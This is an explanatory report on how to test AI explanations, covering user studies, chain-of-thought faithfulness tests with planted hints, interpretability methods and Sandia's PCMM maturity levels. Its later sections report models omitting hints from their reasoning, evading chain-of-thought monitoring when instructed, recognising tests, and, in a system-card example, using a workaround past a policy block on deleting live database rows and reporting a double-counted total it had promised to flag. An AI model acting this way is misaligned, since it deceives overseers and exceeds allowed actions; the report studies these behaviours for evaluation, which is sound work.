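Laboratory participants have to look at the explanation because it is on the screen, but people at work can ignore it. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues describe a study in which Sandia researchers gave a SHAP display to a working team of eleven security analysts. The analysts investigated alerts about files that might contain malware, and the display listed the features that had most influenced how the model classified a file.

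The researchers recorded the analysts' clicks for 36 days before introducing the display and 43 days afterwards. The model raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to events needing further investigation. They opened an older explanation tool in two of the nine events before the change, and the new display in two of the eight after it. Only one analyst answered the survey on trust and satisfaction.

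The paper's abstract states that the explanations did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. The data give little evidence either way, because the logs recorded whether analysts agreed with the model, not whether they were right. Even if they had recorded this, seventeen events would have been too few to tell whether accuracy improved. The usage records are more informative, since they show that the team rarely consulted explanations even before the new display arrived.

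Nyre-Yu and colleagues give several reasons. The analysts had to leave their main screen to find the display, some had missed the training, and checking the model was not part of their job. They could also examine the suspicious file itself, which was often quicker than working out why one of several detection tools had flagged it.

The researchers interviewed the three people at Sandia who maintained the malware detection model. Their work included looking for wrong predictions, deciding whether each file was really malicious, and adding useful cases to the training data. All three said the explanation display lacked the most important item, the model's confidence in its verdict. It also showed only the ten most influential features, so they couldn't tell how strong the total evidence was on each side. They wanted to know what in the file had triggered a feature and to compare the file with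 similar ones.

These requests are specific enough to implement, but the interviews don't show that explanations helped anyone improve the model. Retraining could even reinforce the model's mistakes, because the main maintainer trusted the analysts' judgement more than the model's, while the analysts mostly agreed with the model. If the analysts simply accepted a wrong verdict from the model, the maintainer could then use it as training data.

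### Clinicians given a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians spot a bad model in a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The clinicians reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. They assessed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the model was deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations.

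On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of that loss, with a 95% interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a recovery of 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would be well short of the 11.3 lost.

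The explanations did contain the warning, because they pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The students in the wolf and husky experiment made better use of a similar warning, but they knew some machine learning and their task was to judge the classifier. The clinicians were diagnosing patients, and a highlighted area of bone is less obviously irrelevant than a patch of snow. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

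The 2026 review of medical imaging also describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% working alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. In all these medical studies, the prediction changed decisions far more than the explanation did.

| Task | Effect of the prediction | Further effect of the explanation |
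|---|---|---|
| Estimating fetal age | 7.8 days less error | 1.4 days less error |
| Reading brain scans | 5.2 points more accurate | 0.8 points more accurate |
| Diagnosing respiratory failure, standard model | 2.9 points more accurate | 1.5 points more accurate |
| Diagnosing respiratory failure, biased model | 11.3 points less accurate | 2.3 points more accurate |

The explanations helped a little in every row of the table. None of the studies was large enough to rule out a small real benefit. A small benefit could matter to a hospital with thousands of patients, but it would not protect those patients from a biased model.

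### Recent experiments outside the clinic

Some newer studies analyze right and wrong advice separately, with mixed results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one kind of advice and by 3.8 with another. Encouragingly, the explanations did not measurably stop people from overriding wrong advice, but the study found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

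*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a large language model made people rely on the predictions more, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) describes the "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations create unwarranted trust even in incorrect advice.

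In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered once after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation of it. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both times. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The study found no evidence that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

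Other studies found clear benefits. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive text and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) studied how people without medical training understand radiology reports. In some cases, the person's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, but the person switched to the right answer after reading the AI's explanation. An explanation can therefore help even when the advice is wrong, if it draws attention to something in the case that the person can judge for themselves.

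### What the pooled evidence shows

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g = -0.23$). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

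Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations. Their analysis doesn't fully justify this, because an average across many tasks can hide benefits in some and harm in others. They suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI, but had too few studies to check.

In their later paper *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which yielded 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$). Unlike in their earlier work, the gain over people alone was significantly larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

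The larger gain is a reason to run more trials, but the explanations may not have caused it, because the experiments with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. The comparison with people alone also can't show whether anyone accepted more wrong advice.

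### Why results differ by task and user

The relative skill of the person and the model explains much of the variation in how well they work together. In the 2024 analysis, combinations outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better alone ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks.

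| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who know a task well may also know when to distrust the AI. This matters for interpreting the positive results on deceptive text, because when people do little better than guessing, anything that makes them follow a more accurate model will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation. A tester can check for this by measuring how often people accept wrong advice.

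An explanation is also more useful when people can check it against the case. A reader can judge whether a highlighted phrase in a radiology report supports the conclusion, but a clinician can't so easily check whether a bright patch on an X-ray should count towards pneumonia. The engineer can check "the wall is thin" by measuring the vessel's wall, while a share of 0.5 for the wall gives her nothing further to check.

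The evidence on expertise is less consistent. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of X-rays in which explanations helped non-experts in the task but did not significantly help experts. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* describes a study of predicted reoffending in which attributions worked best for people with some knowledge of the subject. These findings may be compatible, because the X-ray study measured performance, while the reoffending study measured understanding and how well people's trust matched the model. Experts may understand an explanation better but improve their performance less by using it.

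Averages can also hide large differences between individuals. With explanations, one clinician in the ultrasound study went from agreeing with the model 49% of the time to 98%, and another went from 97% to 69%. A team should therefore report results for each user and check whether anyone does worse with explanations. If there are only a few users, the team could choose a display for each one, provided it tests those choices on new cases.

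Finally, a team should compare the explanation with other ways to use people's time. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined a method in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides the cases where they disagree. This method was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers. The method needs a second person for some cases, but a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can't sway the first person.

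## Judging explanations of large language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike a credit-scoring model, it can write explanations of its own answers without extra software. Many current models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer. An engineer could give such a model the inspection notes on a pressure vessel and get back several paragraphs of reasoning, a recommendation to withdraw the vessel from service and a short list of reasons.

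A language model's written explanation is part of its output, and it may omit what actually influenced the recommendation. Researchers can also look inside the network for the mechanism that produced the answer, and an explanation of this kind is a claim about the network's internal calculations. Both kinds of explanation need to be tested for fidelity, stability and fitness for the decision. Deletion curves and similar scores don't apply directly to written explanations, because a paragraph of reasons doesn't give each feature a number.

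### Testing a model's account with planted hints

To test whether a chain of thought reports what influenced an answer, researchers add an influence themselves and look for it in the text:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor believes it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
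4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The share that does is the faithfulness rate.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this test with six kinds of hint on questions from two standard exams for language models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. Further training that rewarded only the final answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

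Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The table leaves out the category that reordered the answers instead of adding text. The table shows two ways of judging the same reasoning. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. In the second, a keyword search accepted any text that mentioned the hint in typical words, and three other models judged the rest.

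| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects the answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
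| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint has the highest rate by one method and the second lowest by the other. A text might contain a mention of the professor and a promise to solve the problem independently, followed by a weak argument for the professor's answer. The keyword search would count that text as faithful even though the promise denies the professor's influence. Claude's criterion is closer to fidelity, but Young had no human labels to check either method against.

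The rates also depend on the wording of the hints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, as judged by Claude. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the gap. Across the 12 models, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was not strongly related to model size. A company choosing a model therefore can't treat a published rate as a fixed property of that model.

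Some of the switches may not have been due to the hint. Adding any sentence to a question can change a model's answer, and some of those changes will land on the hinted option by chance. With the first hint in the table, 650 of 5,976 answers (11%) switched. If 3% of answers would have switched by chance, the hint had no influence in more than a quarter of these cases, and a chain of thought that didn't mention it was correct. A tester can estimate the chance rate by adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead of the hint. Young's design did not include this control.

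The tester should also count how often the explanation claims that a hint influenced the answer when the answer stayed the same. Otherwise, software that attributed every answer to the hint would score 100%. Tests that use wrong hints may also overstate how often a model acknowledges hints. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

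### How much silence proves

For an engineer reading one recommendation, the practical question is what to conclude when the text doesn't mention a suspected influence. Suppose that a manager's note in the file, asking for vessels to return to service quickly, sways the model in 30% of cases, and that the reasoning never mentions the note otherwise. If the reasoning acknowledges the influence with probability $r$, the chance that the note swayed a recommendation whose reasoning is silent about it is

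$$\frac{0.3(1-r)}{0.3(1-r) + 0.7}.$$

If the model discloses an influential note 25% of the time, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an explanation that doesn't mention the note lowers the probability that it influenced the answer only from the engineer's initial 30% to 24%. At a disclosure rate of 70%, roughly Young's overall rate, the probability falls to 11%. The omission is then useful evidence, but the engineer would learn more by removing the note and running the model again.

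Even this assumes she can see the whole chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Among 10,506 answers that followed a hint, such words appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The keywords included common words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons. Young suggests that training may teach models to leave the hint out of the answer, but many answers may also have been too short to discuss influences, because the prompts asked for exactly one option. Either way, an auditor who sees only the answer usually won't be able to detect the hint's influence.

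### Contradictions, edited reasoning and repeated runs

Hints test only the influences that someone thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes signs of unfaithful reasoning that appear without hints, including different lines of reasoning that support the same answer to contradictory questions. An engineer could ask whether vessel A is more likely to fail than vessel B, and whether B is more likely to fail than A. If the model answers yes both times, with one argument about wall thickness and another about vibration, it probably produced the arguments to fit the answers. The study found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

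Another approach is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, which would show that the answer depended on the text. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them. How much the answers changed varied considerably between tasks. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is removed, the model didn't need that text, but the text may still describe the right factors, since the model could have used them before it wrote anything.

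Young ran each prompt once, at a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so these results don't show how stable the explanations are. A team should run the same prompt many times at the settings it will use in practice, try rewordings that keep the same meaning, and compare the reasons across runs that end in the same recommendation. If half the runs give the wall as the cause and half give vibration, one run is a poor basis for choosing a repair.

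The engineer can test whether the explanation is fit for the decision by using it to make a prediction. If vibration is the main reason given for withdrawal, she can change the notes to describe a vessel without vibration and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, the explanation didn't identify a repair that would change it.

### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

An incomplete chain of thought can still help someone catch dangerous behaviour. Monitorability is how well a reader, often another model, can detect such behaviour from the text. It is a weaker requirement than fidelity, because a monitor can catch sabotage that leaves some trace in the reasoning even if the text omits other causes of the model's answers.

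Models can become harder to monitor as they improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better able to control what its chain of thought contains, and the text is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to, but these results are a poor guide to how often evasion would happen without such instructions in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and it saw no evidence of reasoning concealed in unrelated text. It still concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

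Anthropic has reported similar signs in Claude Mythos 5.1. The model's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with it, describes it as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model's written reasoning can also become harder to follow without any evasion. An earlier card, for Mythos 5, reported that the model's reasoning contained more jargon and was somewhat harder to interpret than that of previous models.

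Future models may put less of their reasoning into words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times before writing the next token. The experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer see a model's reasoning steps at all. They did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

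### How sparse autoencoders work

Researchers who don't want to rely on a model's text can examine its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. A single activation usually helps represent many unrelated things, so the raw numbers mean little to a person. A sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network, rewrites the activations as a combination of features that people may be able to name.

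1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the list of activations $h$ at one layer for each token.
2. Convert $h$ into strengths $z$ for a much larger number of features, then use those strengths to rebuild the activations:

$$z = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

3. Adjust the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

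4. Find the texts on which each feature is strongest, and have a person or another language model suggest a label for it, such as "corroded metal".

In the third step, the first term penalises errors in the copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Developers also limit the size of the columns of $W_d$. Otherwise, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every strength and enlarging the columns to compensate.

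A feature's label is a guess based on examples. A feature that responds most strongly to texts about corroded metal may also respond to texts about old ships, so someone has to test the label on new texts, including ones that activate the feature only weakly.

### How circuit tracing works

A list of features doesn't show how the network gets from the question to the answer. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic presented in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), proposes a path between them for one prompt:

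1. Train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use their features to predict a layer's output from its input. Together they can replace part of the original network.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Hold fixed its attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and add correction terms so that the replacement gives exactly the same result on this prompt.
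3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature. With the attention pattern fixed, this is the feature's strength multiplied by a weight.
4. Remove the weak links and group features with similar meanings. The remaining graph is the proposed mechanism.
5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to activate features for Texas as an intermediate step before outputting Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the output changed to Sacramento.

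The same paper compared a mechanism with the model's own account of it. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. The answer of 95 was right and the account was plausible, but the graph showed a different calculation. Hint tests could not have revealed this discrepancy, because the calculation did not involve a hint. However, this is only one example from one model.

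### Testing a claim about a mechanism

Suppose an analyst claims that a language model recommends withdrawing a vessel because a feature for "thin wall and vibration" becomes active. The first thing to check is how much information the autoencoder lost. Testers put the rebuilt activations $\hat h$ back into the model and measure its error in predicting text, called the loss. A common score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\hat h}}{L_0 - L_h},$$

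where $L_h$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\hat h}$ is the loss with the rebuilt activations, and $L_0$ is the loss with all these activations set to zero. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is $7.6/8 = 95\%$. The score looks excellent because setting the activations to zero ruins the model. The remaining increase of 0.4 could still be the difference between a capable model and a much weaker one, and the lost information might include the reason for the recommendation.

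Next, the analyst intervenes by switching the feature off to see whether the recommendation changes, then does the same with unrelated features of similar strength. Without this comparison, a change might only show that damaging the network alters its output. Intervention also separates information the model contains from information it uses. If the notes mention the vessel's age, researchers can probably detect age in the activations, even if it has no effect on the recommendation.

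Interventions share the weaknesses of tests that delete features. A forced activation may be unlike any that occurs in normal use, and another part of the network may carry the same information and compensate for the change.

Comparing a complicated method with simple baselines shows whether it adds anything. One baseline, the difference in means, subtracts a model's average activations on texts without a concept from its average on texts with it, and uses the result to detect or strengthen the concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared simple and complicated methods in the benchmark *AxBench* (2025), using two of Google's Gemma models. Ordinary prompting was best at steering the models towards a concept, and methods such as the difference in means were best at detecting concepts. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

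Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results in March 2025. When it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, linear classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did better than classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features, especially on kinds of data absent from training. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures in *SAEBench* (2025) and found that gains on proxies such as reconstruction did not reliably lead to better practical performance. In the same year, Heap and colleagues applied the randomisation check by training autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature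 describes something the model learned.

These results are evidence against using autoencoders to detect concepts or control a model's behaviour. But an autoencoder can suggest a concept that nobody thought to look for, which the analyst can then test by other means. A simple classifier cannot do this because it needs labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance.

Finally, the tester should measure how much of the model's behaviour the mechanism covers. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without correction terms, their best replacement model chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time. For the vessel, a successful intervention on one set of notes supports a claim only about those notes. A broader claim needs a random sample of notes, such as the 59 cases, all without a failure, required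 for a 5% limit.

### Interpretability in a release decision

Developers have begun to use evidence from a model's internals when they assess a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, includes a section on internals in its chapter on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic used this evidence to examine the model's intent without relying on its chain of thought.

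Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which translates the activations at each token into a short text description. An AI agent built on Claude looked for discrepancies between these descriptions and the visible text. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the results.

In one task, the model audited expenses and found that overlapping rules would count one receipt twice. Its visible reasoning included a plan to include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced descriptions such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt did not mention grading. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. In another task, the model used a workaround after a policy block stopped it from deleting rows in a live database. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as having approved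 this, but the record contains no such approval.

In the expense case, the report did not match what was promised in the reasoning, and a careful reader could find this mismatch without the tool. The tool adds a possible cause, which is less certain. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, warns that this kind of translation may confabulate, or produce descriptions with no basis in the activations. According to the summary, Anthropic regards consistent mentions of a concept across many tokens as solid evidence. Repetition makes a random error less likely, but a systematically biased translator would also repeat its errors. The summary also describes a stronger kind of test, in which researchers amplified patterns associated with emotions and found that positive ones increased destructive actions while negative ones reduced them.

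The sample also limits what the Opus 5 analysis can support. Anthropic examined transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and took the activations from an earlier training snapshot, not the released model. The results can suggest possible causes of some bad behaviour, but they can't show how common that behaviour is or whether it is absent elsewhere. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a previous card, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the Opus 5 analysis because Claude did much of the investigating.

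Interpretability seems to have had a supporting role in the Opus 5 assessment. The executive summary's paragraph on alignment cites an automated audit of behaviour and monitoring of internal use, but doesn't mention the findings about the model's internals. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk "very low". The earlier summary for Mythos 5 did include a finding about internals. Anthropic wrote that its analyses indicated the model was aware, while performing some destructive actions, that they were transgressive.

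By September, Anthropic had raised the risk rating to "low". The Mythos 5.1 card attributes this to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so outward behaviour prompted the change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the same rating three weeks later. Both cards refer to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), whose case on misalignment has eight main claims. One is that severe and widespread misalignment has not gone unnoticed. That claim has four supporting claims, only one of which is based on the alignment assessment.

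Giving interpretability limited weight is reasonable while the tools remain hard to validate, but other evidence has weaknesses too. In the Opus 5 card, the UK AI Security Institute reports that the model could tell the institute's test scenarios from real use 95% of the time when asked to compare pairs. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model can recognise the test. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the newest Claude models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent ones. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also said it combines monitoring during training, transcript reviews, external tests and interpretability research.

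### Whether language models explain human decisions

Researchers also use language models to explain why people make their decisions. In a May 2026 position paper, *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang argues that the evidence doesn't yet justify calling this explanation. Wang separates three claims about what a model does. It predicts decisions if it captures patterns in what people choose. It generates rationales if it writes coherent and plausible reasons for those choices. It explains decisions only if there is good evidence that its account tracks what produced or shaped them.

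Suppose a language model correctly predicts which vessels an experienced inspector will condemn, and adds that she worries about vibration. The model could be basing its predictions on wall thickness and taking the remark about vibration from textbooks on vessel inspection. Its explanation would then be false, even though its predictions are accurate and the reason it gives is convincing. According to Wang, current studies mostly offer accurate predictions or convincing reasons as evidence, or show that writing out reasons helps a model to predict. Reasons that improve predictions are stronger evidence, but they can still be rationalisations that happen to support the right prediction.

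Wang sets four requirements for crediting a model with an explanation:

- The claim must name its target, such as a preference, a rule of thumb or the information a person attended to.
- The evidence must rule out weaker alternatives that the study's design makes plausible, such as one system that predicts the choice and another that writes a story about it afterwards.
- The evidence must suit the target. Eye movements may test a claim about attention, and changing the facts of the case may test a claim about a cause.
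- The conclusion must stay within the tasks, people and level of analysis that the study covered.

For the inspector, the target would be her use of vibration readings. Researchers could give her files that differ only in these readings and see whether her decisions change as the model's account predicts. They could also show a second language model only her decisions and ask it to explain them. If its explanation predicted the effect of the new readings equally well, the test would not support the first account over the second.

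Wang anticipates several replies. Some researchers hold that accurate prediction is a major scientific achievement even when the mechanism is unknown. Wang agrees, but sees no reason to call prediction explanation. Others take the pragmatic view that an account is an explanation if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts this for explanations meant for users, but keeps the stricter standard for scientific claims. This distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because someone who relies on a false reason for a decision may contest the wrong thing.

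Another reply is that people are also unreliable about their own reasons. Wang cites experiments in which researchers secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices, and people then gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. Wang answers that psychologists already treat such reports as data that need checking, so the comparison supports caution about both people and models. The last reply is that language models may explain decisions in limited settings, for example as part of a tested psychological model. Wang does not rule this out, because the paper's claim concerns only the evidence so far.

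One could also object that the standard has no clear stopping point, because Wang sets no numerical threshold and a critic can nearly always invent another rival account. The standard limits this by requiring named rivals that the study's design makes plausible, but two careful reviewers could still disagree about which ones qualify. The paper also discusses existing studies and reports no new experiment, so a single well-designed study could overturn its conclusion for a particular task.

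Wang writes about human decisions, and he notes that whether an explanation matches a model's own calculation is a separate question. But the second requirement suggests a way to test a model's account of its own answer. A team can give another language model only the question and the final recommendation, ask it to write the reasons, and use each account to predict what the first model will do when the facts change. If the other model's account predicts just as well, the test provides no evidence that the first model has special access to how it reached the recommendation.

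## Maturity levels for explanations and the Sandia proposal

Testing an explanation for fidelity, stability and usefulness produces scores, reports and unanswered questions. Maturity levels are grades that help people judge whether this evidence is thorough enough for the decision.

### Sandia's scheme for simulations

Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) proposed Sandia's scheme, PCMM, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*. Engineers already used graded scales for software, spacecraft and simulations. The three had tried these scales and found the grades hard to interpret, mainly because it was unclear whether a grade described the work or its results. One scale for validating simulations started at "It runs first time step" and ended at "Model uncertainty is negligible and fully validated." That top grade is a claim about accuracy, whereas PCMM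 grades only the work.

Oberkampf and colleagues also rejected the common practices of believing a simulation because its physics is more detailed than a rival's or because a brilliant scientist produced it. Under PCMM, assessors instead grade six elements separately.

| Element | What assessors examine |
|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | How much of the real system's detail the simulation keeps |
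| Physics and material model fidelity | How far the equations rest on physics instead of fits to data |
| Code verification | Whether software errors or weak algorithms distort the results |
| Solution verification | Whether numerical errors or human mistakes distort the results |
| Model validation | How carefully analysts have compared the results with experiments |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | How thoroughly analysts have traced uncertainties and their effects |

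Every element has four levels. The level a project needs depends on the consequences of a wrong decision and on how much the decision relies on the simulation.

| Level | Evidence | Consequence | Reliance on the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judgement and experience, with little or no assessment | Low | Minimal, as in a first exploratory study |
| 1 | Some informal assessment and some internal review | Moderate | Some, as in preliminary design |
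| 2 | Some formal assessment and some peer review | High | High, as in final design |
| 3 | Formal assessment, nearly all of it by independent reviewers | High | The decision rests mainly on the simulation, as when it replaces tests of the complete system |

Levels 2 and 3 have the same consequence but differ in reliance. The 2007 report is inconsistent about who should review the work at level 2. Its summary specifies reviewers from outside the organisation, while the detailed descriptions allow an informal or internal review.

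### The uncertainty row from level 0 to level 3

Suppose engineers use a conventional simulation to find the stress in the wall of a cylindrical pressure vessel. For a wall that is thin compared with the radius, the stress is approximately

$$\sigma = \frac{p\,r}{t},$$

where $p$ is the pressure, $r$ the radius and $t$ the thickness of the wall. The radius is 500 mm. The pressure varies from day to day between 1.8 and 2.2 megapascals (MPa). Because of a lost record, nobody knows whether the wall is 8 mm or 10 mm thick. The stress must stay below 111 MPa.

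At level 0, the engineers may run the calculation once with their best guesses. With 2 MPa and 10 mm, the stress is 100 MPa, and they judge from experience that the margin is large enough.

At level 1, they carry the uncertainties through the calculation but may treat them all alike and make many strong assumptions. For example, they might assign each thickness a probability of one half. The stress then ranges from 90 to 137.5 MPa, and they would report that it exceeds the limit half the time.

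At level 2, the engineers have to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is real variation, like daily changes in pressure. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, like the thickness of the wall, which has one true value that nobody has measured. If the wall is 10 mm thick, the stress varies between 90 and 110 MPa and never exceeds the limit. If it is 8 mm thick, the stress varies between 112.5 and 137.5 MPa and always exceeds it. So "half the time" was wrong in either case, and a single measurement would show which case is true. At this level the engineers also calculate how sensitive the stress is to most of the inputs, estimate the numerical error that their method of tracing uncertainty introduces, and obtain some peer review.

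Level 3 requires analysts to treat both kinds of uncertainty comprehensively, including doubts about the model itself, such as whether the simple formula holds near a weld or a pipe connection. They must also make no significant assumptions, show that the numerical errors are small, and have independent reviewers check the analysis.

### Required levels, caps and summaries

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Assessors may award fractional grades, and Oberkampf and colleagues suggest 1.5 for an element that meets about half of the level 2 requirements. They also cap the grades for validation and uncertainty at two levels above the lower of the two verification grades, because agreement with an experiment means little if numerical errors might have produced it.

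Assessors should grade the work before comparing it with what the project needs, so that the requirement doesn't influence the grade. In the 2007 report's example, the six grades are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the required levels are 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Code verification and physics meet their requirements, while uncertainty falls short by three levels. Sandia National Laboratories (2010) described using such gaps to prioritise work and allocate resources.

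Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against combining the grades into one number. They compare an average to estimating the strength of a chain by averaging its links. But they expect managers to demand a summary anyway, so they recommend always reporting the lowest, average and highest grades together:

$$\left(\min_i s_i,\ \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i,\ \ \max_i s_i\right).$$

An invented example has four subsystems with six grades each. The summary of these 24 grades gives their minimum (0.0), average (1.1) and maximum (2.0). A manager who sees the zero can ask where it came from.

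A higher PCMM grade doesn't mean the predictions have become more accurate, though users often read it that way. Oberkampf and colleagues give the example of a team that studies uncertainty for the first time and finds that variation in weld strength has a large effect. The grade rises from 0 to 1 and the predictions don't change, but the decision maker now knows how uncertain they are.

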